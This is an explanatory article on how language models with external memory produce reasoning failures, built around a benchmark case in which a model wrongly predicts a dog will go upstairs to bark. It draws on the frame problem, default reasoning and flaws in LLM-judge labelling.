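# Reasoning failures in which a language model retrieves the right facts but adds unsupported steps

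## How a model answers from stored memories

In research on the memory of AI assistants, a reasoning failure is a wrong answer from a language model that had been given the right facts. Sometimes the model adds something the facts do not support. Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) report one such case in *MemFail*, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for the software that gives language models a long-term memory. The model had notes describing a dog's barking routine on an upstairs balcony, and the question placed the dog downstairs. The model predicted the routine anyway, because the dog might trot upstairs. They attribute the error to the model's reasoning rather than its memory, for reasons that depend on how the notes reached the model.

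### Why assistants need a memory outside the model

A language model draws on two sources when it writes. Its parameters are the numbers fixed by training, and its prompt is the text that arrives with each request. The prompt cannot exceed a maximum length, called the context window. Nothing carries over from one request to the next unless software puts it into the next prompt. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the need for memory to these limits.

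Suppose a user asks an assistant in March for help with a packing list and mentions that she is deathly allergic to peanuts. In May she asks the same assistant what to cook for her birthday. The model's parameters hold nothing about her, so the assistant can account for the allergy only if the March sentence, or text derived from it, is in the May prompt. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) uses a missed allergy record in medical triage as its example of a potentially life-threatening omission.

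The simplest remedy is to paste every past conversation into every new prompt. Providers charge by the token (a word or a piece of one), so each exchange costs more than the last. If each turn adds L tokens, turn t sends about tL tokens, and the total bill grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. Discounts for repeated text slow this growth but don't stop it. A memory system is software that summarises past conversations, stores the result and retrieves parts of it for a model to use later. It costs more at the start but less per question afterwards. In *Beyond the Context Window* (2026), Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit calculated that for a history of 100,000 tokens, the memory system becomes cheaper after about ten turns. Their later comparison of three memory systems, *Total Recall at What Cost?* (2026), had more varied results, because such systems also make model calls to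 extract and clean up facts. One configuration was cheaper from the start of the conversation than sending the full transcript, but another was still not cheaper after 400 turns.

Replacing a full chat history with stored memories can make answers much less accurate. On LongMemEval, a test of recall over long chat histories, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit found that GPT-5-mini answered 82.4% of questions correctly from the full history but 49.0% from a memory system, which had reduced about 101,600 tokens per user to an average of 2,909. The reduction removed some of the information needed to answer the questions. A full history doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since GPT-OSS-120B scored 48.2% with all of it in the prompt. Memory can also outperform a long prompt. Du cites MemoryArena, a benchmark of interdependent tasks spread over several sessions, on which replacing an active memory with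 a long prompt cut task completion from over 80% to roughly 45%.

Long prompts also seem to make models worse at using what is in them, though researchers disagree about why. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models on document questions at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All of them did worse on the longer input, with a median loss of 10.4 percentage points. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that length is mostly not the cause, at least when a model has to look something up. Liu hid a statement giving a four-digit code in a long prompt and varied the text around it. For one small open model, 32,000 tokens of neutral filler barely affected accuracy, while filler that imitated the format of the hidden statement reduced it to between 11% and 21%. Liu's models are tiny by current standards and the task is artificial. Still, real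 documents rarely consist of neutral filler, so both results may well be right. If they are, choosing carefully what goes into a prompt should help even when there is room for everything.

### One fact through the pipeline

Garg and colleagues break every memory system down into three operations: summarisation, storage and retrieval.

Summarisation turns a conversation history, H, into a shorter version, H′. Most systems use a language model for this. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit tested a set-up that runs on Mem0, an open-source system, in which GPT-5-nano reads the conversation segment by segment and writes out short, self-contained facts. From the packing-list conversation, it might record "User is deathly allergic to peanuts" and "User is going to Lisbon in April", but omit the number of socks.

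Storage takes H′ and the existing database, M, and produces an updated database, M′. The system may append the new facts, merge them with old ones, overwrite old ones or do nothing. Mem0 leaves the choice to a language model, which can add, update or delete entries.

Then nothing happens until May. When the user asks her question, Q, the system searches M and returns a small set of entries, R: the retrieved memories. The usual method is top-k retrieval. The system converts each stored entry into an embedding, a long list of numbers (1,536 of them in Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's set-up) that places texts with similar meanings close together. It converts the question in the same way and scores every entry m against the question q by the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

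cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

A score closer to 1 means the two vectors point in more nearly the same direction. The system ranks the entries by score and puts the top k in the prompt. The rest are left out, even if they are important. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit set k to 20, which came to about 1,046 tokens per question. StructMem, one of the four systems that Garg and colleagues tested, instead stores a graph of entities and their relations and returns the part of the graph around whatever the question mentions.

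Searching by similarity can miss useful records. The question "What should I cook for my birthday on Saturday?" does not sound much like a sentence about an allergy, so entries about last year's party or a favourite restaurant may well score higher. Du argues that a user's message is often a poor search query, and that the hard part is finding the most useful records when the software can only measure similarity.

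Duplicate entries make retrieval from stored memories worse. In the experiments of *Memory in the Loop* (2026), agents had to respect five constraints, which they saved and later looked up through a window of eight entries. The agents kept saving the same constraint in different words, up to four copies of it, and the copies crowded other stored constraints out of the window. The average score was between 3.6 and 4.8 out of five, depending on the model. It rose to between 4.8 and 5.0 when a check stopped the agents from saving duplicates.

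Last, the system places R in a prompt with the question and sends it to the answering model, which *MemFail* calls the test-taker. This need not be the model that wrote the summaries. Garg and colleagues always use gpt-5-mini to answer, whatever model the memory system uses internally. In the prompt, they allow the answering model to use the memories "if they are helpful" and ask it to restate any it relied on. The answering model receives R but no other part of M, so the memory system has succeeded if R includes the allergy.

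### Four places where the answer can fail

Garg and colleagues define one type of failure for each of the three operations and a fourth for what happens afterwards. The model can mishandle the information about the peanut allergy at any of these four stages.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | H′ loses or distorts a detail that the answer depends on | "Deathly allergic to peanuts" becomes "allergic to peanuts" |
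| Storage | The system does not properly work H′ into M | M already lists an allergy to penicillin, and the system rejects the new allergy as a contradiction |
| Retrieval | M holds the entry, but R does not | The top 20 entries are all about birthdays, restaurants and wine |
| Reasoning | R holds the entry, and the answering model still gets it wrong | The model reads the entry and suggests satay, supposing that she has outgrown the allergy |

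The summary example comes from *MemFail*. The entry is still true, but it omits the allergy's severity, and a model that knows only of an allergy might think it enough to serve the peanuts on the side. Du describes how this gets worse when a system summarises its own summaries. An instruction never to call the production database directly, for example, may survive the first pass but be lost by the third because it came up only once.

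Garg and colleagues describe two forms of storage failure. A system may keep an outdated fact ("Dan likes pizza", after Dan has said he now hates it), or it may reject a new fact that is compatible with an old one (that Dan also likes burgers).

The user's dinner contains peanuts whether the retrieval or the reasoning failed. But anyone trying to fix the assistant needs to know which one failed, since a better search will not help a model that already had the entry and reasoned that it did not apply. *MemFail* aims to distinguish the two failures, which a single accuracy figure cannot do.

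Garg and colleagues explicitly attribute reasoning failures to the answering model rather than the memory system, and measure them only "for completeness". This is reasonable for a benchmark of memory systems, but it leaves reasoning failure as something of a leftover category. The label shows an engineer that the error came after a correct retrieval, but very little about what the error was. It covers a model that invents a recovery from the allergy, one that overlooks the entry, and one that hedges when the entry answers the question.

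Reasoning failures are not always easy to distinguish from retrieval failures either. *MemFail*'s definition of retrieval failure also covers a search that returns entries similar to the question but wrong for the context. If R contains both the allergy and a misleading note about a friend who loves satay, and the model follows the note, the definitions alone are not enough to decide which label applies.

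### Three things called retrieval

Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "retrieval" or a near-synonym for getting information out of three kinds of memory. In *Memory in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) call these external memory, such as a searchable store of documents; contextual memory, which comes from the current input; and parametric memory, which sits in the model's weights. They complain that the field has not agreed whether a document fetched by a search counts as external or contextual. The allergy entry is external while it sits in M and becomes contextual once it is in the prompt.

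From here on, "retrieval" means retrieval from an external store, as in *MemFail*, unless the context makes another meaning clear.

After the memory system has finished, the answering model still has to retrieve facts from its prompt, which is a separate skill. Whitecross and Rahimi (2026), in *RecaLLM*, call it in-context retrieval. They gave five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a large dictionary of keys and values. Sometimes the prompt named the key to look up, and sometimes the model had to work out the key by solving a maths problem. The models still solved the maths well, but they then looked up the value much less accurately than when they had the key from the start. Even when Whitecross and Rahimi inserted the correct key and the exact opening of the entry into a model's half-written answer, the model often made up the value. *MemFail*'s scheme would count an error like that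 as a reasoning failure, even though the model reasoned correctly and then failed to copy the value.

Conflicting statements also lower accuracy. In shorter prompts, of up to about 2,000 tokens, Liu found accuracy of 97% to 100% when nothing contradicted the hidden statement, but 25% to 52% when at least one other statement gave the same key a different value. An old entry about how much the user enjoys peanut butter could plausibly make the allergy harder to retrieve in the same way. In *LongReasonArena*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2025) use the word even more broadly, to include a model looking things up in its own earlier working, such as to check whether a number has already appeared. Models that search long inputs well still often fail at this.

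The third sense is retrieval from training, which many researchers call recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 could reproduce 95% to 98% of the facts when the prompt recreated the passage where each fact had appeared. When they had to answer without first writing out intermediate steps, the same models could not reliably answer ordinary questions about 25% to 33% of the facts. Writing out the steps let them answer questions about a good share of those facts.

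For the birthday dinner, the memory system has to find the allergy in the store, and the answering model has to pick it out of the prompt and recall from training that satay sauce contains peanuts, a fact that was never entered in the memory system. If only the fact about satay is missing, the result still looks like a reasoning failure.

### LLM judges and reasoning traces

Researchers rarely read thousands of answers themselves, so they usually pass the question, the reference answer and the model's answer to an LLM judge. The judge is another language model, or another copy of the same one, and it marks the answer right or wrong or, in *MemFail*, names the kind of failure. Zhang and colleagues warn that such judges favour answers in certain positions and answers like their own. The second bias could affect *MemFail*'s results, because gpt-5-mini both answers and grades there.

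A reasoning trace is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before or with its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should examine these steps because the final answer alone shows little about how a model went right or wrong. For example, a model could propose mushroom risotto because it checked the allergy or simply by luck, and the answer would be the same. The trace may distinguish the two cases, but only if it accurately records how the model reached its answer.

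## What counts as an unsupported step

The barking dog in *MemFail* is a terrier named Nacho, who appears in the part of the benchmark that tests conditional facts. Each item in that part involves an exclusive condition, meaning that a person or pet does something only when the condition holds. Garg and colleagues put this rule in a short essay among unrelated facts about the same person or pet and give the essay to a memory system. In a later conversation, they ask whether the behaviour would occur in a particular situation, which may or may not meet the condition.

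### The Nacho case

The original rule was that Nacho launches a loud four-minute barking routine at passersby "only when he is perched on the upstairs balcony". In response to the question, the memory system returned two entries. According to the first, Nacho "usually begins the theatrical barking performance" from his high perch on the balcony. (The change from "only" to "usually" raises the separate question of whether the memory was correct.) The second, a short profile, describes Nacho as very alert and loud for his size, with a practised routine of about four minutes. He loves high places, especially the balcony, which he patrols at dawn, and he likes pats and a quiet treat after barking.

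In the question, a delivery person has reached the gate while Nacho sits downstairs by the front door. Will he start his balcony routine?

The model answered "Probably," reasoning that Nacho often goes up to the balcony to start the full routine. It said he would likely "trot upstairs to the balcony" and perform as usual, or else bark a warning from the door. The expected answer was no, because Nacho performs only on the balcony and he was downstairs at the time. Garg and colleagues call this a reasoning failure. The model had correct memories of where the routine happens, and the question included Nacho's position, but the model predicted the routine by "adding an unsupported transition".

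The model's answer follows the balcony rule, since Nacho climbs the stairs before he barks. If the answer had him barking by the front door, anyone could have found the error by comparing two sentences. But nothing in the memories contradicts Nacho going upstairs, and it is a plausible thing for a dog to do. If the answer is wrong, it is because this step lacks support, and whether it does depends largely on what "support" means.

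### What follows from the rule

Let Bark(t) mean that the routine is under way at time t, and Balcony(t) that Nacho is on the upstairs balcony at t. The rule is then:

Bark(t) → Balcony(t), for every t

The question supplies Downstairs(now). To connect the two, a reader needs a premise so obvious that nobody would bother to write it down, which is that a dog downstairs is not on the upstairs balcony:

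Downstairs(t) → ¬Balcony(t), for every t

These three lines prove ¬Bark(now): Nacho is not performing at this moment. Unfortunately, nobody asked that. The question was whether he *will start*, which concerns some later time t′, perhaps a minute away. All the rule contributes there is that he must be on the balcony at t′ if the routine is under way at t′. The evidence fits a future in which he stays by the door, and it fits one in which he runs up and barks. Getting to "no" takes one more premise:

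Downstairs(t′), for every t′ in the period the question covers

With that line, "no" follows. Neither the memories nor the question contains it.

The expected answer depends on two unstated premises, that downstairs is not the balcony and that Nacho stays where he is. The model's answer also depends on two, that he will go up and that he will perform once he gets there. "Unsupported" therefore can't mean "unstated", because the expected answer would then be unsupported too.

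Garg and colleagues probably meant their questions to be about a single moment. In their introductory example, a negotiator named Sylas draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation. He has just been meditating instead, and the question is whether he would draw a map "now". If "now" is taken literally, the short proof above is enough. A reader asked "Will he start" may look ahead, especially when the actor can change the condition in ten seconds, as Nacho can by climbing the stairs. In another *MemFail* item, a woman named Eldra weaves pressed leaves into bookmarks in autumn, but the question is set in March, and she cannot change the season.

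### Ordinary arguments leave premises out

Leaving premises out is normal. An argument with an unstated premise or conclusion is traditionally called an enthymeme. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, trace the habit to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that a speaker should not give more information than the occasion requires. If the audience already accepts a premise, such as "Downstairs is not the balcony", stating it only slows the argument down. Pastor and Oostdijk add that speakers can also leave a premise out to avoid objections because it is weak.

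Some additional premise can make any argument valid, so checking whether one exists can't identify unsupported steps. Pastor and Oostdijk take this point from the older literature on argument. One can simply add the conditional "if these premises hold, so does this conclusion". For Nacho, the conditional would be that if a delivery person is at the gate and Nacho is by the front door, he will go upstairs and perform. The prediction then follows, but adding a premise to the opposite effect would make the answer "no" follow too.

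Pastor and Oostdijk still use validity to check that no step remains hidden. For the content of the missing premise, they rely on the philosopher Douglas Walton's argumentation schemes, which are common patterns of everyday reasoning, such as arguing from authority or from cause to effect. An annotator who supplies a premise must identify the pattern that connects it to the conclusion. An evaluator can treat a model's answer the same way, first writing out the steps until the conclusion follows, then checking what justifies each one.

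The second stage leaves room for judgement. At least three annotators read each of the 1,482 tweets about covid or immigration in Pastor and Oostdijk's collection. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.516, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Angry tweets are harder to interpret than the example of the dog on the stairs, but graders would probably still disagree sometimes under any rule about unstated premises.

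A stricter standard could avoid this problem. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) accept a step only if each of its claims is directly supported by the source text or follows from it by valid deduction. By that standard, the claim that Nacho stayed by the door is as unsupported as the claim that Nacho went upstairs, so the only acceptable answer is that the evidence does not settle the question. Preferring "no" requires a reason to treat staying put differently from moving.

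### The assumption that things stay as they are

Researchers in artificial intelligence have studied this issue since the late 1960s as the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with an object that is painted blue and then moved to the garden. A person would conclude that the object in the garden is blue. In classical logic, this does not follow from the rules that painting an object changes its colour and moving it changes its position, because moving it could also change its colour without breaking either rule. One could add a rule for each property that an action leaves unchanged, but M kinds of action and N properties would require almost M × N extra rules.

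People seem to use a single default instead, the common sense law of inertia. *Circumscription As A Solution to the Frame Problem* (1985) states it as "Generally, things remain as they were". The word "generally" is a problem for classical logic, in which a new premise can never cancel an old conclusion. Someone reasoning by default has to withdraw a conclusion on learning of an exception, such as the object being moved into a pot of paint. Logics that permit this are called nonmonotonic. In the standard example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), a reasoner hears that Tweety is a bird, infers that Tweety flies, and withdraws that conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin.

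One such system suits the Nacho case particularly well. The event calculus, in the version that Shanahan, in *The Event Calculus Explained*, sets out, works with facts that can change over time, a list of events, and rules for which events start or stop which facts. One of its axioms is:

HoldsAt(f, t) ← Initially(f) ∧ ¬Clipped(0, f, t)

Clipped(0, f, t) means that some event ended f between time 0 and time t. A fact that was true at time 0 is still true at t unless something has ended it. Shanahan then adds two defaults, that actions have no unexpected effects and that no unexpected events occur. Both rely on circumscription, which keeps a category as small as the premises allow. Applied to events, this means that only the events the premises require occur.

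Nacho's initial state is Downstairs, and the event that would end it is GoUp. The only event on the list is the delivery person's arrival, which is not GoUp, and no premise makes one cause the other. So GoUp does not occur, nothing clips Downstairs, and Nacho is still downstairs at t′. The rule about the balcony then gives "no". The missing premise was added as a default, and one more memory would cancel it: "Nacho runs to the balcony whenever someone comes to the gate."

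Shanahan shows that a lot of routine thinking depends on the same assumption. For example, if eating makes someone happy and they eat at noon, they are still happy at 12:05, provided nothing upsets them in the meantime.

#### Prediction, planning and explanation

Shanahan also separates kinds of reasoning by their starting point. In prediction, the reasoner knows which events occur and their effects, and works out what will be true. In planning, the reasoner starts from a desired outcome and looks for events that would bring it about.

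The model's answer has the form of a plan. The outcome is the barking routine. Its precondition, that Nacho is on the balcony, is unmet, and trotting upstairs is an action that makes it true. As a plan for getting Nacho to bark, this is flawless. As a prediction, it lacks any reason to think that Nacho will carry it out. (Whether the model did anything like planning internally is a further question, which its written answer can't settle.)

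People also reason backwards from an outcome to explain it, and in doing so they are often right to add an unseen event. Someone who finds the streets wet may infer that it has rained. Similarly, if the question had said that Nacho was by the front door when the delivery came and in the middle of his balcony routine a minute later, and had asked how that happened, "He went upstairs" would be a good answer, since under the rule he must have got to the balcony somehow. The model added the same event, but in the actual question nobody has heard any barking for it to explain. This difference is why it matters that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* limits its subject to inferring what will happen from what normally happens, and treats inference to the best explanation as something else.

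#### The gun that unloads itself

The default is hard to state precisely. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, described a situation in which someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a living person. Everyone expects the person to die. Hanks and McDermott wrote down the obvious axioms, added an instruction to keep abnormal changes to a minimum, and found that two stories satisfied them. In one, the shot kills the victim, which counts as abnormal because being alive normally persists. In the other, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim survives. Each story contains one abnormality, so the instruction rules out neither, and the victim's death can't be derived in the logic.

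The unloading resembles Nacho's trip upstairs because in both cases an unmentioned event occurs in a gap in the story and reverses the outcome. *The Logic of Persistence* explains that such gaps arise because a description of the world can include actions at some times without covering other times. The evidence about Nacho, for example, does not cover the next minute.

Shanahan fixes this by minimising events and effects separately, so that a surprise about one can't offset a surprise about the other. In *Motivated Action Theory*, Stein and Morgenstern (1989) propose a logic in which actions happen only if something motivates them. This helps with dogs, which, unlike guns, move about on their own. Someone defending the model would also start here, by arguing that Nacho has a motive because a stranger is at the gate and he barks at passersby from a perch he loves.

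This step is somewhat unsupported. The memories show that Nacho likes the balcony and likes barking, but he might either run up to his perch whenever a visitor arrives or bark at passers-by only when he already happens to be there. The dawn patrols fit the second possibility at least as well as the first.

### Should the default win?

A reasoner needs some presumption of this kind. Pollock, in *Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World*, describes a robot that has to compare two meters but can look at only one at a time. When it turns to the second, it must assume that the first still reads what it did a moment ago. Pollock argues that the robot could not learn from experience which things are stable, because checking whether an object has changed means recognising it as the same object later, and recognition depends on most of its visible properties having stayed the same. So the presumption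 has to come first, and experience can only refine it.

A more practical argument is that the exclusive condition has no effect if a model is free to assume that the dog moves. Whether Nacho is on the sofa, in the garden or in the bath, the same reasoning applies: he will probably go upstairs and start. The answer then no longer depends on where he is, even though his position is the point of the question. By Grice's principle, a speaker who mentions that the dog is downstairs does so because it is relevant.

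On the other side, the presumption is only as strong as the thing it is about. Pollock's version weakens over time. If a fact has probability ρ of still holding after one unit of time, its probability after Δt units is:

½(2ρ − 1)^Δt + ½

If ρ is 0.9 per minute, for example, the fact is 90% likely to hold after one minute, 66% after five and 55% after ten, when the presumption gives almost no support. Pollock also lets a known rate of change replace the general presumption. A meter reading tends to stay as it is, whereas a terrier who has noticed a stranger may not stay still for long. The *MemFail* question doesn't specify a period, and "he's still by the door" is much more likely to hold for the next ten seconds than for the next ten minutes.

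One might even drop the presumption for Nacho's position entirely. Shanahan describes a way to switch inertia off for a particular fact after a particular event. In the example, somebody spins the chamber of a loaded gun before firing, and one can then prove in the calculus neither that the victim lives nor that the victim dies. If the delivery person's arrival has the same effect on Nacho's position, "no" loses its support but "probably" doesn't gain any, so the right answer would be that one can't tell.

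When two defaults conflict, the more specific one takes precedence, which is why penguins don't inherit flight from birds. If the memories recorded that the dog usually runs upstairs for visitors, that habit would override the general presumption that dogs stay where they are, and the model would have been right. The memories contain no such habit. Sometimes neither default is more specific. The usual example is Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker, and so presumably a pacifist, but also a Republican, and so presumably not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a cautious reasoner then draws neither conclusion, while a bold one treats both as permissible. Even the bold reasoner has no grounds for thinking that the dog probably went upstairs.

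Philosophers have also questioned whether the default is justified. The usual justification is that most things don't change when something happens. Jerry Fodor objected that this depends on what counts as a thing. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so turning the fridge off changes a fact about every particle in the universe. A general theory of inertia has to explain why such facts don't count. The problem matters little in Nacho's case, because being downstairs is clearly a proper fact about a dog.

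On balance, "no" is the better answer, though the answer key makes it look more certain than it is. "Not unless he goes upstairs" would be better still. The arguments against the default don't support "probably", because that answer needs positive evidence that Nacho will move.

### How likely the trip would have to be

How much evidence would it need? Since Nacho performs only on the balcony, the chance of a performance is:

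P(routine) = P(goes up) × P(routine | goes up)

Suppose, for illustration, that Nacho barks 90% of the time once he is upstairs. "Probably" means more than 50%, so the probability that he goes upstairs must exceed 0.5 / 0.9, or about 56%. If he barks only 70% of the time, it must exceed about 71%. Even if he always barks once upstairs, he must be more likely than not to go up. The model's answer therefore requires that Nacho will probably go upstairs, not just that he might.

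The memories seem to offer more support than they do because they are easy to read in the wrong direction. They show that Nacho is likely to be on the balcony *if he is barking*, but the question is how likely he is to bark *if he is downstairs and a visitor comes*. Suppose he is downstairs at the start of 100 deliveries. He goes up to the balcony on 20 of them and barks on 18 of those. Every time he barks, he has gone up first and is on the balcony, as the rule requires. But he barks on only 18% of the deliveries.

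The second half of the model's sentence makes things worse. The model predicted that Nacho would either go up and perform or at least raise the alarm from the door. If he barks at the door on 75 of the other 80 deliveries, the whole sentence is true 93 times out of 100. But the question was only about the balcony routine, which can be unlikely even when he is very likely to do one or the other.

### A definition and a test

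A step is unsupported if it is not stated in the evidence, does not follow from it, and is not a default assumption that the evidence and common knowledge justify. An unsupported step that adds an event or a change of state, such as the dog going upstairs, is an unsupported transition.

To decide whether such a step is what made an answer wrong, one can check four things:

1. The prompt contained the facts needed to answer the question.
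2. The answer relies on an event or state that is not among those facts.
3. Neither the evidence nor a reasonable default licenses that event or state, at the strength the answer gives it.
4. Without it, the rest of the reasoning no longer supports the answer.

Nacho's trip meets all four conditions. The prompt gives the balcony rule and his position, which are enough to answer "no" on the default assumption that he stays where he is. The prompt doesn't mention the trip or make it more likely than not. Without the trip, Nacho is downstairs and the routine belongs upstairs, so the routine doesn't apply.

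Under the third check, how much support a step needs depends on how strongly it is worded. "He might go upstairs" only has to be possible, and it is. "He'll probably go upstairs" has to be more likely than not, and "he'll go upstairs" has to be close to certain. Graders will still disagree about what is reasonable, as Pastor and Oostdijk's annotators did. It may help to ask them in how many of 100 situations that match the evidence the event would occur. If one grader says 30 and another says 40, they disagree about the number, but both answers are too low to support "probably".

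The fourth check tests whether the answer logically depends on the step, not whether the model would have answered differently without it. Without the step about the stairs, a model might still reach the same answer another way. The check also excludes harmless inventions. If the model had answered "No, he's downstairs, and he'll be worn out after his dawn patrol", the claim that he'll be tired would be unsupported, but the answer wouldn't depend on it.

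Three invented cases show how the checks come apart.

**The tablet.** Tomasz takes his tablet only with breakfast, and on weekdays he has breakfast at eight. It is 7:45 on a Tuesday and he is in the shower. Will he take his tablet this morning? "Yes, with breakfast," the model answers. As in the Nacho case, the condition is unmet, the model adds an event that will meet it, and the behaviour follows. But here the memory of when Tomasz eats supports that event, so the answer passes at the third check. A grader would be wrong to reject it because Tomasz is not at breakfast at 7:45.

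Ines practises the cello only in the music room at her school, which closes at six. It is nine in the evening and she is at home. Asked whether she will practise tonight, a model answers, "Probably, since the caretaker may let her in." This step is unsupported because the facts don't mention a caretaker, and without one the room is closed to her. It is more clearly unsupported than the step in the Nacho example, because dogs often go upstairs, but caretakers rarely open schools at nine in the evening so that a student can practise.

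Suppose a café gives free refills only to members, and Omar has coffee there most mornings. Asked whether he will get a free refill tomorrow, a model answers, "Yes, a regular like him will have joined." The claim that he joined is unsupported, but the case fails the first check because nothing in the prompt settles whether he is a member. The model should have said so. Before blaming its reasoning for the whole problem, an evaluator needs to check whether the memory system held the missing fact but failed to deliver it.

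### Errors that look similar

The answers below are invented examples of several other things that can go wrong with the same question.

| Answer to the question about Nacho | What it is |
|---|---|
| "Yes. He runs up to the balcony every time the gate opens." | A fabricated fact: the memories contain no such habit |
| "Yes. He does his routine for anyone who passes." | A missed condition: the balcony has dropped out |
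| "Maybe. It's hard to say with dogs." | A hedge: the model adds no event and doesn't commit to an answer |
| "Probably. He'll trot upstairs and start." | An unsupported transition |
| "Not from the door. He may run upstairs, but that's a guess." | A legitimate guess, marked as one |

The real answer does not fit neatly into one row. The claim that Nacho "often goes up to the balcony to start the full barking routine" sounds like a recorded habit, so a grader could reasonably call it a fabricated fact. It is partly true, since a dog who patrols the balcony at dawn and performs there must get up there fairly often. But the memories don't show that he goes up in order to bark at someone he has noticed from below. The prediction itself is a transition, which is harder to check. A grader can look for a claimed habit in the memories and find it missing, but there is no record of the next minute,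 so the grader has to judge how likely the prediction was.

Garg and colleagues' two other examples of reasoning failure show the same boundaries. In one, Marek gives his carved wooden coin only to friends of at least seven years, and the person asking has known him for eight. The expected answer was yes, but the model answered "Probably — but not guaranteed". This counts as a hedge because the model did not invent an event.

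In the other example, the model was asked whether Eldra would weave her autumn bookmarks in March. It said maybe, and speculated that she might have finished bookmarks left over from before. This is an unsupported state, and it wouldn't support the answer even if it were true, because having finished bookmarks is no reason to expect Eldra to weave more. By contrast, Nacho's trip upstairs would have made the routine possible if it had happened. That makes the trip the more persuasive mistake, and a grader who checks only whether the steps follow from one another will miss it.

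## Whether the retrieved memory was correct

The diagnosis in the Nacho case is that the model received the right facts but reasoned badly from them. Garg and colleagues assign a reasoning failure only when the retrieved memory is "correct and relevant". But in the original rule Nacho barks "only when" he is on the balcony, while in the entry that reached the model he "usually" begins there. Under the second wording, Nacho might also bark by the front door, which the original rule excludes.

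The appendix to *MemFail* sets out three reasoning failures in enough detail to compare the original fact with what the model read.

| Case | Original fact | What the model read | Expected answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nacho | Barks "only when" he is on the upstairs balcony | "Usually begins" there | No | Probably |
| Marek | Gives his wooden coin "only to" friends of at least seven years | After seven years he is "usually ready" to offer it | Yes | Probably |
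| Eldra | Weaves pressed leaves into bookmarks "during autumn" | Presses "autumnal foliage" and weaves it into bookmarks | No | Maybe |

In each case, the model hedged where the answer key is definite, and the memory it retrieved was too vague to support the key's answer.

### The same loss under a different label

A fourth case makes the Nacho label hard to defend. Pixel watches birds only from the kitchen windowsill, and the question was whether Pixel would do so anywhere else. The memory system stored that Pixel sits on a windowsill watching birds and is often drawn to the one in the kitchen, but not that Pixel never does it elsewhere. Garg and colleagues call this error a storage failure because the memory places Pixel in the kitchen only "usually or often".

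Nacho's memory also includes the place but omits the word that excludes other places, so if Pixel's memory was faulty, Nacho's was too.

Garg and colleagues also count this defect as a summary failure, listing the loss of an "exclusivity qualifier" alongside the loss of a condition or a threshold. They apply it to Captain Aurelio, who recites a naval proverb only when someone offers him black tea. His memories linked the proverb to a cup, but not to black tea, and did not make the condition exclusive. This is a less exact match, since Aurelio's memories lost the tea as well. By that standard, the Nacho case was a summary failure before the answering model read anything.

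### What the judge had to check

An LLM judge assigns the labels in *MemFail*'s results, and its instructions set a somewhat different standard. They tell it to find a summary error if any of these is true:

- The condition has disappeared, so that the behaviour looks unconditional.
- The condition has become too general. "After 5pm" must not turn into "in the evening", nor "when raining" into "in bad weather".
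- The relation between condition and behaviour is inverted, confused or ambiguous.
- So much detail is missing that a reader could not reliably tell whether a given situation satisfies the rule.

A reader of Nacho's memory can easily tell that the front door is not the balcony, so the memory passes the last test. But a situation that fails the condition justifies a "no" only if the condition is exclusive, and the list does not ask whether it is. The instructions still allow a strict judge to object that "usually" makes the relation ambiguous, or a lenient one to accept the memory.

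The instructions also differ between the two versions of the conditional-facts test, which Garg and colleagues call Easy and Hard. In the Easy version, one sentence of the essay contains the whole rule. The judge counts a fact as stored only if it keeps its condition and its meaning, so losing the word "only" can be a storage failure. In the Hard version, the essay spreads the rule over several sentences. The judge counts it as stored if some form of the behaviour and some form of the condition appear anywhere in the store, even if the memory system has attached them to the wrong person.

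This could explain the Pixel label. Pixel's memories include both the birdwatching and the kitchen windowsill, so they would pass the Hard storage check but could fail the Easy one. In the notes to their code, Garg and colleagues also list storage and retrieval as the targets of the Easy version and summary as the target of the Hard one. If Pixel comes from the Easy set and Nacho from the Hard set, the judge may have followed its instructions both times, and the inconsistency would be in the instructions.

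The judge's last check, whether the answering model used the memory correctly, puts the model at a further disadvantage. The prompt for this check contains the original fact and a note that it was among the retrieved memories, but not the memories themselves. The judge therefore compares "probably" in the model's answer with "only when" in the original fact, even though the memory the model read said "usually".

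People agreed with 98.4% of the 364 judge labels that Garg and colleagues checked by hand, but neither the people nor the judge labelled any of the 364 cases a reasoning failure. The agreement rate therefore shows that the judge is good at separating the other categories, but not how well it recognises reasoning failures.

### A rule that the essay may never have stated

In the Hard version, the memory system may have lost nothing. The generator that writes these essays has to split each rule into three sentences, one describing the behaviour as a habit, one describing the condition as part of the character's life, and one loosely linking the two. At least one unrelated sentence must separate any two of these, and the whole essay is 8 to 12 sentences long. Garg and colleagues wanted to test whether a memory system can put a rule together from scattered evidence, so they banned "only when",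 "only if", "only after", "unless", "except when", "whenever" and plain "if", which would reveal the rule.

In the paper's worked example, Gideon paints tiny sailboats inside used teacups when a childhood keepsake has made him wistful. The linking sentence begins "It's usually in those wistful, quiet moods". The question is set just after someone has found his old toy soldier, and the expected answer, yes, is reasonable. If Gideon were instead cheerful, with no keepsake nearby, "probably not" would be a good answer. A flat "no" would go beyond the evidence, because nothing in the excerpt rules out his painting sailboats when he is cheerful.

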